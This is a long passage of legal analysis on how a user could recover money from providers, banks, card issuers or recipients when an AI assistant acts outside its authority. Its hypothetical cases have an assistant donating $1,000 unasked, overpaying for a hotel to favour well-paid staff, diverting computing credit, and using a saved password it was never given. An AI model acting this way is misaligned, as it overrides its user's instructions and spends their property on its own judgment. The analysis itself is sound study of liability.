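Charities sometimes repay such money without a judgment against them. Effective Ventures UK and Effective Ventures US, two charities that housed many effective altruism projects, received donations in 2022 from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its foundation. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of defrauding its customers. According to *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*, the two charities paid the FTX bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and the foundation that year.

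The charities paid under two settlements, so no court decided whether they had to. But the estate had a strong bargaining position, because US bankruptcy law allows it to reclaim gifts that an insolvent company made in the two years before filing. Recipients who acted in good faith have a defence only to the extent that they gave something of value in return. The US settlement needed court approval, according to an Effective Ventures reply in *habryka's quick takes*, a thread on the movement's online forum.

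The charities got no discount for money they had already spent. They paid partly with what remained of the FTX donations and partly with money from other donors who knew about and supported this use. A small charity without such donors might have had to close projects. The claimant had a team of bankruptcy lawyers and nearly $27 million to recover, while the user has $1,000 at stake and would have to pay for a lawyer.

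### Gifts that are hard to recover

If the malaria charity is in another country, the user may have to sue there, or win at home and then ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment. Either could easily cost more than $1,000.

Splitting the money makes recovery even less practical. The charities in the Diplock case had received more than £1,400 each on average, a sum worth suing for in the 1940s. If an agent sends $5 to each of 200 people, the user has 200 separate $5 claims. Filing a small claim in California costs at least $30, so the user would lose money on each one unless the recipient also paid the court costs.

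Cryptocurrency payments can be easy to trace, because anyone can follow them from wallet to wallet on a public ledger. But a wallet address doesn't reveal its owner's name, and no bank can recall the payment. A recipient can also sell quickly, as the man who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens did within about fifteen minutes. People who bought those tokens in good faith would get to keep them, so a claimant would have to pursue him for the proceeds.

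Some benefits leave nothing to return. In the diverted effort, the user's computing credit went into research that anyone can read, and its readers haven't received any of the user's property. The Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in *In re Diplock's estate* (1948), because some charities had used the money to alter their buildings. It observed that an alteration may add nothing to a building's value, or even reduce it, and so leave "no monetary trace". In the tilted choice, the hotel's staff may have received some of the extra $120 as wages, but they did work in exchange for it.

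### Taking money back from people in need

Many people would find it distasteful for a user to sue the malaria charity, because the money would otherwise protect children from malaria and the user might spend it on a television.

But the charity has a poor argument for keeping money it hasn't spent. Once it knows what happened, it can no longer plead ignorance. If it then refuses to return the money, it is choosing to use the user's money without permission, just as the agent did. It could reply that the money does more good where it is, but the agent could say the same, and a charity that accepted this argument would have no reason to turn away stolen donations. Even if the original gift was justified, it doesn't follow that the user should bear the cost.

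The user has a stronger moral case than the Diplock relatives did, because the user never chose to give anything away. Diplock wanted charities to have his money, and some of the relatives who claimed it hardly knew he existed.

The objection is more convincing when the recipients are poor. If the agent sent the $1,000 directly to a family who spent it on rent, they would probably have no defence under Lord Goff's test, because they would have had to pay the rent anyway. Yet Lord Templeman thought that a recipient who spent stolen money on a trip round the world they would never otherwise have taken should owe nothing. The defence can therefore treat people who spend a gift on necessities worse than people who spend it on luxuries.

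Salmons discusses a real case of this kind, *Bank of America v Arnell*. A woman innocently received £25,750 from a fraudster, kept £750 and spent it on ordinary living expenses. Salmons thinks trust law is right to leave such people alone, because whoever made the improper transfer is responsible for the loss, and that person's inability to pay is a poor reason to make someone innocent pay instead.

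This seems right for the family, who could lose their home if they had to repay $1,000. It's less persuasive for a large charity that would have bought the nets anyway. The charity is $600 better off at the user's expense, and it could repay the money without taking a net from anyone who already has one.

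## What can a user claim today, and from whom?

If the charity won't return the money, the user has to recover it from someone other than the assistant. Software has no legal personality, so a court can't give a judgment against it, and it owns nothing that could satisfy one. Wu, in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, cites the traditional view in agency law that programs are instruments of the people who use them. On this view, the provider behind a program, rather than the code itself, can hold and exceed a user's authority. The user's possible defendants are therefore the provider, the bank or card issuer that made the payment, and the merchant that received it.

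It's less clear whether the assistant is the provider's instrument or the user's. If it is the provider's, the provider seems to have spent the user's money on the malaria donation. If it is the user's, the user seems to have made the payment.

The closest US ruling comes from Amazon's suit to keep Perplexity's browser agent from shopping on its site for users. A trial judge barred the agent in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban in August. Wu explains that the court reasoned that the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers, with the agent's help. This reasoning helps people who want to use agents, but a bank could use it to argue against refunding a user, since a user who is treated as the shopper is presumably also responsible for paying.

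The analogy is loose, since the court was interpreting an anti-hacking statute. The ruling also depended on this agent running in a browser on the user's own computer, whereas many agents run on their provider's servers. Wu would ask whether the agent was acting for the user or the provider, and would hold the provider responsible once the provider used the session for its own ends. The donation fits neither case, because the user never asked for it and the provider gained nothing from it.

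### The provider's terms

People who sign up for an assistant accept terms that its provider wrote. In late 2025, the US consumer terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not guarantee accuracy and capped the company's liability. OpenAI's cap was $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was larger. Anthropic's was $100 or six months' payments, and Google's was $200 or 12 months' fees. Anthropic also made users responsible for the actions its services took for them. Companies revise these terms often, so the details may have changed.

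On those figures, a user paying $20 a month could collect at most $240 from OpenAI or Google and $120 from Anthropic. Even if the user proved the whole $1,000 claim, they would get less than a quarter of it. For someone on a $200 plan, all three caps would exceed $1,000.

California law governed all three sets of terms, and it limits such caps. Under it, a company can't use a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the California Supreme Court applied that rule to caps as well as complete exemptions, though not to claims for breach of contract alone. A provider that secretly trained its assistant to favour hotels with well-paid staff might therefore lose its cap. If the preference was an accident of training unknown to the provider, the cap would probably still apply, even though the assistant chose the hotel on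 purpose.

The terms also affect where a user can bring a claim. OpenAI required most US users to take disputes to individual arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge, and barred class actions. Users could opt out within 30 days, and small claims court remained available. Anthropic's and Google's general consumer terms did not require arbitration and sent disputes to courts in northern California.

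The US Supreme Court enforces bans on class actions even when nobody would sensibly sue alone. *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) began with a couple who objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. If 10,000 users each overpaid $120 for a hotel, they would lose $1.2 million in total, but under a clause like OpenAI's each would have to bring a separate $120 claim.

### Contract

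A contract claim needs a broken promise, and providers mostly promise access to a service, not that the assistant will put the user first. A user could argue that a provider offering an assistant for errands implicitly promises that it will do only those errands. The provider would point to the clause that makes users responsible for actions the assistant takes on their behalf. But that clause doesn't obviously cover a donation nobody asked for, and courts tend to read unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them.

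The clause is harder to overcome in the hotel case, because the user did ask for a booking. The user has a claim for the diverted effort only if the plan promised a fixed amount of usage, and the provider could settle that claim cheaply by restoring the allowance.

Some users get their assistant from a travel company or a shop that licenses the model from a developer. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, which points out that contracts between such businesses don't bind consumers. The travel company can't reject a customer's claim just because the developer has agreed to cover the loss.

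### Negligence

A negligence claim doesn't depend on a promise, but the user would have to show that a reasonably careful provider would have prevented the gift, for instance by making the assistant ask before paying anyone new. This would be fairly easy to show if the provider's tests had shown the assistant donating users' money.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The user still has to show that the provider owed them a duty and broke it.

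A negligence claim is difficult because courts usually reject such claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't follow from an injury or property damage. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), a man lost his home to foreclosure and blamed his bank for mishandling his requests to modify his loans. The California Supreme Court held that the bank owed him no duty of care in negligence over those requests, because his claim grew out of the loan contracts and his loss was purely financial. A user who is missing $1,000 has also suffered a purely financial loss.

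There are exceptions. Lawyers and accountants can owe their clients compensation for careless work that causes only financial loss, and businesses can be liable for careless statements. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, is the best-known example with a chatbot. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded him about C$650, plus interest and fees.

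If the assistant falsely told the user that it had found the cheapest suitable hotel, the user's case would resemble *Moffatt*, and the user might recover the $120. If it only sent the confirmation, the user would have no false statement to sue over. The passenger in *Moffatt* was also dealing with the airline whose discount he wanted, while an AI provider would point to its warnings that the assistant makes mistakes.

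### Conversion

Conversion means treating someone else's property as one's own. The claim is attractive to the user because they don't have to prove carelessness, and an honest mistake is no defence. US courts generally allow a conversion claim over money only if the claimant can identify a specific sum. The $1,000 donation meets that test more easily than the $120 that was part of a hotel bill the user authorised.

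In *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003), a domain name registrar transferred a valuable domain to a con man who had sent it a forged letter. The Ninth Circuit let the rightful owner sue for conversion, and thought it fair to hold a company responsible for giving away someone else's property even if it wasn't at fault. A user could argue that the provider did the same with the $1,000. The provider would reply that it never held the money and that the assistant was acting as the user's instrument. No court seems to have decided this question.

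*Kremen* also confirms that conversion under California law can cover intangible property. That could help a user who owned the computing allowance, but most subscriptions give only a right to use a service.

### Deceptive practices

Consumer protection law suits the tilted choice better, because it deals with what people were led to expect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers about something likely to affect their decisions. For example, DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer.

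Consumers can't sue under the FTC's statute, but most states have similar laws that let them. In New York, a successful claimant gets their actual loss or $50, whichever is more, and a judge can award up to three times the loss, capped at $1,000, if the company acted knowingly. For the hotel booking, that would mean $120, or up to $360.

The user has to prove that the *provider* misled people. The claim would be strong against a provider that advertised an assistant "that always gets you the best price" while knowing that the assistant often paid extra to reward good employers. It would probably fail against one that called its product "your helpful assistant", since that promises nothing definite. Some providers also publish documents about how their models should treat users. A user could cite one as a promise of loyalty, but the documents mostly describe aims, and the providers admit that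 training doesn't always achieve them.

A claim about the donation would work the same way. The provider's omission could be deceptive if it knew that its assistant sometimes gave money away and didn't tell users, but it's hard to say that anyone deceived them if nobody knew.

Regulators may take a broader view. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney told a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This is an opinion, and no court has adopted it as a rule.

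### Bank transfers and Regulation E

Calling the bank about a strange payment is sensible if a thief made it. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments from personal accounts, covers debit cards and most online transfers. Under this rule, a customer who reports a stolen card within two business days loses no more than $50.

Under the rule, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. The malaria donation seems to qualify, since the user had authorised only bill payments and got nothing from the gift.

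But the definition leaves out transfers by a person to whom the customer gave the card, password or other means of access, unless the customer has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. According to the official interpretation of the rule, the customer is fully liable even if the person exceeds the authority given. The interpretation gives family members and co-workers as examples and doesn't mention AI agents (송, 2026, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*). Neither courts nor regulators appear to have applied it to one.

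A user might argue that the exception can't apply because Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither, but this could easily backfire. If the assistant is only a tool, the bank can say that the customer made the transfer, so nobody else started it. If the provider is the relevant person, the exception applies because the user gave the provider access.

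The user's argument is stronger if they never gave the assistant the means to pay. Suppose the user linked the account through a connection that only lets the assistant read balances, and the assistant found a saved password and used it to make the donation. The user didn't give it that password, so the donation looks more like a theft.

Telling the bank promptly also protects the user against future payments. If the user discovers the first $1,000 gift on Monday and tells the bank that the assistant no longer has permission, a second gift on Wednesday is unauthorised, and the bank has to bear the loss. The user can't recover the first gift this way.

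The hotel payment isn't unauthorised at all, since the assistant had permission to book either hotel.

### What US banks changed in autumn 2026

In October 2026, several of the largest US banks moved to stop outside agents from making payments. CNBC reported on 13 October that JPMorgan Chase was blocking agents such as Meta's Muse from accessing accounts directly. The next day, Bank of America told CNBC that it was limiting agents' access to deposits while it worked out who would be liable for payments the agents authorised (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). The bank wants a human to approve money leaving an account. Citi also said it did not let outside agents log in or carry out transactions.

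By 19 October, the broker Charles Schwab was also blocking Muse, dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Customers could still let approved services read their balances.

These limits protect users better than a later lawsuit would, because an assistant without access to the account can't give away the balance. But the banks also have a commercial reason for them. Albu cites an estimate by Apollo's chief economist that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. An agent could move that money to an account that pays interest, and paying 3% to keep it would cost the three banks $47 billion a year.

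In November, banks addressed what happens if a customer lets an agent in anyway. PNC changed its terms on 18 November, and Citizens emailed its customers the same week to warn that they would be responsible for everything their AI assistants did. Citi (2026) added a section on outside AI agents to its online user agreement, a change that PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) reported on 20 November. Citi cautions customers against using such agents and treats whatever an agent does as authorised, including actions that "exceed the authority granted by you", except where the law provides otherwise. It also accepts no duty to check an agent's payments against the customer's instructions.

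Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* (2026), updated the same month, applies this to transfers. The customer accepts that an agent's instructions count as authorised even if they conflict with what the customer told the agent. If a user told the agent to "pay the electricity bill and nothing else" and it made another payment, that payment would therefore still count as authorised under the agreement, even if the user had a chat log of the instruction.

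Wells Fargo uses softer wording in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), a summary of changes effective 24 November, which tells customers that the bank *may* treat requests through an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. The version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) effective 21 May already counted transactions by a customer's representatives as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend". It also required arbitration for most disputes and barred class actions.

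These clauses may not add much, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the statute behind Regulation E, doesn't let customers sign away their rights under it. This may not matter for the malaria donation, because the exception for people with access probably puts the loss on the user already. It matters more if a hacker steals the password from the provider. Citi would treat the hacker's transfers as authorised too, but the customer would have a good argument that the ordinary limits on liability apply, because they never gave the hacker anything. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers in the field expect litigation.

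### Credit cards

For credit cards, a different federal rule, Regulation Z, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct leads others to think that someone is allowed to use the card.

In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man gave his card to a business associate and, by his account, allowed him to charge up to $500. The associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court held that the cardholder owed all of it because he had voluntarily let the associate use the card. A card issuer would make the same argument about the assistant's donation.

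Apparent authority helps the user slightly more than Regulation E does. If the assistant used a card number that merchants could see was for travel only, a charity that accepted it would struggle to argue that the user had made the assistant appear authorized to donate. But an ordinary card number entered into a donation form doesn't show the charity any such limit.

Credit cardholders can also dispute a charge for goods or services they didn't accept, or that didn't arrive as agreed, if they write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. This could help the investor who received 72 eggs, if he sent them back. It does little about the donation, which involved no goods or services to reject, or the hotel room, which the user accepted.

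A card issuer can be more generous than the law requires. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published in November 2026, names American Express as the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect AI purchases. But a deliberate gift to charity may not count as an incorrect purchase, and a pleasant hotel that cost $120 too much is even less likely to. Kiplinger also passes on advice to give an agent a separate account with a small balance. An agent can't give away $1,000 from an account that holds $200 unless the bank allows an overdraft.

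### What payment records can prove

Better records would settle some of these disputes. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 as a shared way for agents, merchants and payment companies to document a purchase. In the original design, the user signs digital "mandates". One sets out what the agent may buy and its limits, and another fixes the exact basket and price. A third shows the bank or card network that an agent took part. The signatures make tampering detectable. Users approve the final basket if they are present, and otherwise sign the limits in advance.

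This would help the user with the unauthorised gift, because they could show a mandate for electricity and water bills and nobody could produce one for a donation. But bank rules, card rules and contracts, not the protocol, still determine who has to refund the money.

In the tilted choice, the same records could hurt the user's claim. If the user had signed a mandate for a hotel under $450, the $420 booking would fall within it. A signature on the final basket would be worse, because it would prove they saw the price and agreed. No mandate records that an equally good room was available for $300, or why the assistant passed it over. The diverted effort involves no purchase, so the protocol records nothing about it.

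Each company's records also tend to cover only its own system. In an example from Fortune, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, the payment service can show the charge, and the AI provider can show the instruction not to buy. All three records may be accurate, yet none connects the charge to the task. The retailer may have seen only a valid access token that the user approved weeks earlier, and not that day's restriction.

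The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on 21 July 2026, would help a little. It would generally require certain agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their own actions, and would have a federal standards agency work on ways to verify what users have authorised. It would not expressly require a single chain of evidence from the user's instruction to the final payment.

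### The European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive seems promising for users. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness, and courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract.

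The directive doesn't cover the user's loss, however. It compensates people for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property, and for the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. Its preamble rules out liability for purely financial loss. A provider could therefore be liable if its assistant wiped the user's family photos, but not if the assistant emptied their bank account. US product liability law generally excludes purely financial loss too.

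The EU's 2019 directive on digital content and services requires a digital service to do what the contract promises and what consumers can reasonably expect, taking the provider's advertising into account. An assistant that gives its user's money away presumably doesn't meet that requirement. The user can ask the provider to fix the service and, if the provider doesn't, can get a price reduction or end the contract. But the price reduction applies to the subscription, so a user on a €20 monthly plan would get back at most €20 for that month.

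Compensation for the donation itself depends on national law. German law is fairly favourable, as it allows claims for financial loss caused by a breach of contract and presumes that the party in breach was at fault unless it proves otherwise. Companies also can't use standard terms to exclude liability for gross negligence. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in claims outside contract. The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and academics, has drafted model rules on consumers' digital assistants, but they aren't binding unless legislators adopt them.

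Europeans may be less likely to need a remedy for the gift, because EU payment law normally requires customers to confirm electronic payments with two separate checks, such as a phone and a fingerprint. An assistant that can't supply the fingerprint has to ask the user. But smaller payments are often exempt, and a user who approves every request without reading it may have authorised the gift themselves.

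### What the user would probably get

A polite complaint may work better than any of these claims. A charity that receives a prompt, credible explanation may refund a card donation, a hotel may cancel a booking before the stay, and a provider may restore $60 of usage to keep a customer. None of them has to agree, and the user has to notice the problem first.

The table assumes a US user on a $20 monthly plan, with liability caps like those of late 2025, unless it says otherwise.

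| Route | Unauthorised gift ($1,000) | Tilted choice ($120) | Diverted effort ($60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, contract | Uncertain; at most $120 to $240 | Probably nothing | Restored usage or up to $60 if the plan promised a fixed amount |
| Provider, negligence | Probably nothing | Up to $120 if the assistant misdescribed the booking | Probably nothing |
| Provider, conversion | Untested; the cap may apply | Nothing | Nothing, unless the usage was the user's property |
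| Provider, deceptive practices | Possibly the loss, if the provider hid a known tendency | $120, or more in some states, if the provider's advertising was misleading | Up to $60, or a state minimum, on the same condition |
| Bank, for a transfer or debit card | Probably nothing for gifts made before the user withdrew permission | Nothing | No payment to dispute |
| Credit card issuer | Probably nothing, unless the issuer offers extra protection | Nothing | No payment to dispute |
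| Charity or hotel | A voluntary refund, or a claim for what the charity can't justify keeping | Nothing after the stay | Nobody to repay it |
| Manufacturer, under the EU directive | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

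## Would making AI providers fiduciaries give users a remedy?

Users can claim so little today partly because providers promise them access to a service but not loyalty. Some scholars and a US senator want providers to owe their users fiduciary duties. Such duties could let the user recover the whole $1,000 after an unauthorised gift, as long as the law also let users sue and stopped providers from capping their liability. They would help less in the hotel and computing-time cases, because the user would still have to find out what the assistant did and why.

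### What the duty would add

If the provider owed the user everything that a human agent owes a client, the user could demand an account and point to the malaria donation, which the provider would then have to justify. Courts usually reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, but they routinely make fiduciaries pay for it. A court could also make the provider give up that month's subscription fee. On a $20 plan, the total could reach $1,020, compared with at most $120 to $240 for a contract claim under the liability caps of late 2025.

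The provider could try to apply the same caps to the new duty. Trust law, for instance, lets the founder of a trust excuse trustees in advance from liability for honest mistakes. So a fiduciary duty protects the user much more if a statute bars providers from contracting out of it.

The user's remedy also depends on what duty the provider owes. The provider might be liable for every disloyal act of its assistant, much as employers are usually liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. The user would then recover the $1,000 even if the provider had tested the assistant carefully and never seen it give money away. Or the provider might owe only reasonable efforts to build a loyal assistant. A careful provider would then not be liable, and the user's position would be roughly the same as under existing negligence law, except that they could recover a purely financial loss from a careless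 provider.

### A duty that Congress would have to create

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues that agency law shows what the duty should contain but can't impose it. Software can't owe the duty, and the provider doesn't easily qualify as the user's agent, since agency requires the principal to control the agent directly. The brief therefore calls for legislation that would put the duty on both the company that trained the model and the company that offers the agent to users, but only within the task the user delegated. The proposal is based on ERISA, the pensions statute in the *Spence* case, which makes people fiduciaries only "to the extent" that they perform certain functions.

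Limiting the duty of loyalty to the delegated task needs careful drafting. The user asked the agent only to pay some bills, so the malaria donation was outside that task, and a literal reading would put it outside the duty too. Agency law avoids this gap by separately requiring agents to stay within their authority, and a statute would need a similar rule.

The brief's general duty to act in the user's best interests adequately covers an agent that tilts its choice of hotel to benefit others. But its more specific obligations mostly concern business interests. Providers would have to disclose referral fees and revenue sharing, and they couldn't steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine users' interests. In one of the brief's examples, a travel agent books an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper ones with better reviews. Without the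 affiliation, this would be close to the tilted choice, but the disclosure and steering rules wouldn't apply because nobody paid for the preference.

Two other proposals in the brief would protect users better against an impartial assistant. The first would require the provider to get the user's express consent before the agent takes certain high-stakes actions or acts in sensitive fields such as financial services. This could have stopped the $1,000 donation. The second would let providers use the data an agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user agreed to more. An assistant that reads its user's bank balance and emails to work out whether they can spare $1,000 is using that data for something the user didn't ask it to do.

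Genasci Smith and her co-authors would start with fields that already have fiduciary duties, such as healthcare and finance, and would cover hotel bookings later, if at all.

### A duty that may already exist

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that many AI developers are already fiduciaries, at least morally. Some people, such as trustees, are fiduciaries because of the office they hold, but Lange puts AI developers among those who become fiduciaries through how they deal with someone. This requires an undertaking, express or implied, to act in the other person's interest, on which that person reasonably relies. Power over the other person isn't enough, since employers have a lot of power over their employees but aren't their fiduciaries.

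In his view, developers give this undertaking by designing an assistant that seems attentive to and concerned for the user, who comes to depend on it. He adds that fiduciary law typically holds people to such undertakings even if their contracts disavow them. A tool used for a single session might not create the duty, but a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months, with custom instructions and a lot of personal context, does. The user who linked a bank account and pays every month would probably be owed the duty. Judges may be harder to convince than philosophers, because they rarely treat a business that sells a standard product as its customers' fiduciary.

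Lange's account fits an impartial assistant better than most do. He says explicitly that loyalty forbids putting either the developer's or third parties' interests above the user's. In his account, as in trust law, a conflict of interest behind the fiduciary's judgment is a breach even if it causes no harm.

Lange treats good faith as a separate duty, concerning a person's reasons for using their authority as they do. A trustee breaches it if her own ideology drives her investments, even if they are competent and profitable. Suppose an update makes an existing assistant start favouring hotels that pay their staff well, but only when prices are equal. The user loses nothing, but on Lange's view they could still object that they never agreed to the change.

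Of Lange's duties, the duty of care is the most useful for the tilted choice. Users see only their own bookings, but the provider can see all of them. If its assistant overpaid by $120 on each of 10,000 bookings, possibly no user would notice, but the pattern would be obvious in the provider's data. According to Lange, a developer that could detect such a harmful pattern and doesn't look for it is in breach, regardless of what it would have done if it had found one.

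None of this gets the user any money by itself. Lange focuses on how developers should organise themselves, not on individual legal remedies. He recommends audit trails, independent reviews of training, and separating the staff who answer for engagement figures from those who make design choices. A user who sued in US federal court over a harmless breach would have to show a concrete injury under *Thole* and *TransUnion*. So for the idle computing time, the user may have grounds for complaint under Lange's proposal but be unable to sue in federal court.

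### Duties to shareholders

The idea of making technology companies fiduciaries is older than AI agents. Goodman (2026) recounts in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that the law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed that digital platforms handle their users' data under constraints like those on doctors and lawyers. Balkin called such companies "information fiduciaries".

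Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen criticized the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Their main example was Facebook. Its directors owed duties to the company and its shareholders, and the company made nearly all its money from advertising that relied on watching its users closely. Shareholders' interests therefore often conflicted with users' interests, and Khan and Pozen doubted that anyone could be loyal to both. They also worried that a vague duty would take the place of stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant companies.

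Balkin replied that directors have no duty to make money by breaking the law. If a statute requires a company to be loyal to its users, its directors must seek profits within that limit, as they do with pollution rules. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that in healthcare and finance, duties to patients and clients already coexist with duties to shareholders and sometimes override them. Lange mostly avoids the dispute by limiting his claim to assistants used over long periods and offering it as an addition to regulation and competition policy.

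Balkin seems to be right about the law, but a company that profits from disloyalty would still be tempted to interpret its duty narrowly, and its users would have trouble noticing.

The objection is much weaker against impartial assistants. Shareholders gain nothing from a malaria donation, and an assistant known for giving away its users' money would soon lose customers, so shareholders and users want the same thing here. A conflict could instead come from the provider's mission. Some AI companies, including Anthropic, are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Those directors might be more open to letting an assistant do good with its users' resources. A statutory duty to users would rule that out, because a company may not break the law to serve a public purpose any more than to make a profit.

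### Can a company make its agent loyal?

Employers and clients normally control human agents through pay, supervision and the threat of a lawsuit. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) doubts that these methods will work well on AI agents, which act at enormous speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret. He thinks agency law is a good way to identify the problems, but that solving them will take new technical and legal infrastructure, including liability rules.

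Riedl and Desai would deal with the problem earlier, by training agents to be loyal. If this works, it's better for the user than any remedy because it prevents the loss. But if an assistant gives away $1,000 of its user's money despite the training, the user can't enforce the training objective as a promise. If providers owed only reasonable efforts, the training would even help the provider's defence.

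Goodman doubts that even the best-intentioned providers can fully control what their agents do. That is a reason to expect less obedience but not to deny compensation, because a provider that can't prevent every unauthorised gift can still pay for the ones that happen and spread the cost across its users. If one user in 10,000 lost $1,000 this way each year, refunding all of them would cost 10 cents per user per year.

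She also raises a problem that money doesn't solve, which is that an agent often has to guess how much its user cares about price, quality, ethics and status when choosing a product. A plausible wrong guess can look just like self-dealing or, in the tilted choice, just like impartiality. A provider facing a claim for $120 could say that its assistant believed the user cared about hotel workers, and the user might not be able to prove otherwise.

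### The AI AGENT Act, clause by clause

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would put duties of this kind into federal law. His office's summary of his AI bills, *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), says that agents will act "with a duty of loyalty to their user". The discussion draft his office published in June, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists specific duties but contains no general duty of loyalty.

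The draft is a good guide to the introduced bill, S. 5051, which went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The U.S. Senate's record of the bill shows the same official title, length (25 pages) and references to other statutes. The duties listed in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's (2026) summary of the bill also match those in the draft.

The draft covers "custodial user agents", meaning software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform, defined as one with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. The biggest banks and travel sites could qualify, but a credit union or a hotel's own website wouldn't. It's unclear whether an agent that qualifies because it shops on one large platform also owes the duties elsewhere.

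The central provision lists three ways in which an agent may not manage its user's purchases, financial accounts or other online activity. One is any way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". This clause doesn't cover impartial diversion, because the malaria charity and the hotel's staff benefit and the agent doesn't. Read literally, it doesn't cover ordinary self-dealing either, where the provider benefits rather than the software, though a court would probably read it more broadly.

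The agent also may not cause "any reasonably foreseeable harm to the user". If an assistant deliberately gives away $1,000 of its user's money, the user's loss is foreseeable. So is the extra $120 for the hotel, unless the FTC or a court decides that paying a fair price for a decent room does not harm the user. Using up the computing allowance is a foreseeable harm if the user was likely to need it that month, but not if it was about to lapse.

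Finally, the agent may not act inconsistently with the user's "directions or reasonable expectations". This clause fits the three cases best. The donation goes against the direction to pay bills. The user's directions didn't settle which hotel to choose, but anyone who asks an assistant to pick one reasonably expects it to choose in their interest. A user whose plan has a fixed allowance can reasonably expect all of it to go to their own jobs. But using it for public health research may not count as managing the user's "online interactions", in which case the provision would not cover it.

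Some of the draft's other duties could also apply. An agent must act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person in a similar position, and a prudent person booking for someone else wouldn't pay $120 for nothing. The agent may use the user's data only as reasonably necessary for the services the user delegated. Like the similar rule in the Stanford brief, this would stop it from studying the user's finances to see what they could afford to give away. It also may not hand its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific authorisation.

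### Records of what the agent did

Under the draft, users could ask to see the real-time records that agents must keep of actions they take "on the user's behalf". In the donation case, these records would tell the user little more than the bank statement does. In the hotel case, they might still leave out the reason for the choice, since Goodman notes that developers can't yet reliably explain why an agent did something.

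The phrase "on the user's behalf" leaves a gap in the case of the diverted effort. The assistant did the research for the public, so a provider could argue that it didn't have to record that work. The FTC should close this gap when it writes the regulations, because otherwise the records could omit the work that the user never asked for.

Unlike a human agent's duty to account, the draft also doesn't make anyone repay what the records fail to justify.

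### When the provider has to answer

Under the draft, providers must take reasonable measures to ensure that their agents comply. An agent's violations count as the provider's own only if they form a "pattern or practice". So if an agent gives away $1,000 once, and its provider had taken reasonable measures, the software is in breach but the provider is not.

This requirement matters less for an assistant trained to be impartial. All copies of a model share the same training, so if it prefers hotels with well-paid staff when booking for one user, it probably does the same for thousands of others, which would be a pattern. The requirement mainly protects providers against claims over flukes, like the 72 eggs.

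The draft is inconsistent about the FTC's power to remove a provider from the register of approved agents. One subsection allows removal if any of the provider's agents "has violated" the duties, which suggests that one violation is enough. Warner's office says in its guide to the draft, *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), that the power is for repeat violations.

Someone who runs an open-source agent for themselves counts as their own provider, so they would have nobody else to complain about.

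### Enforcement without a right to sue

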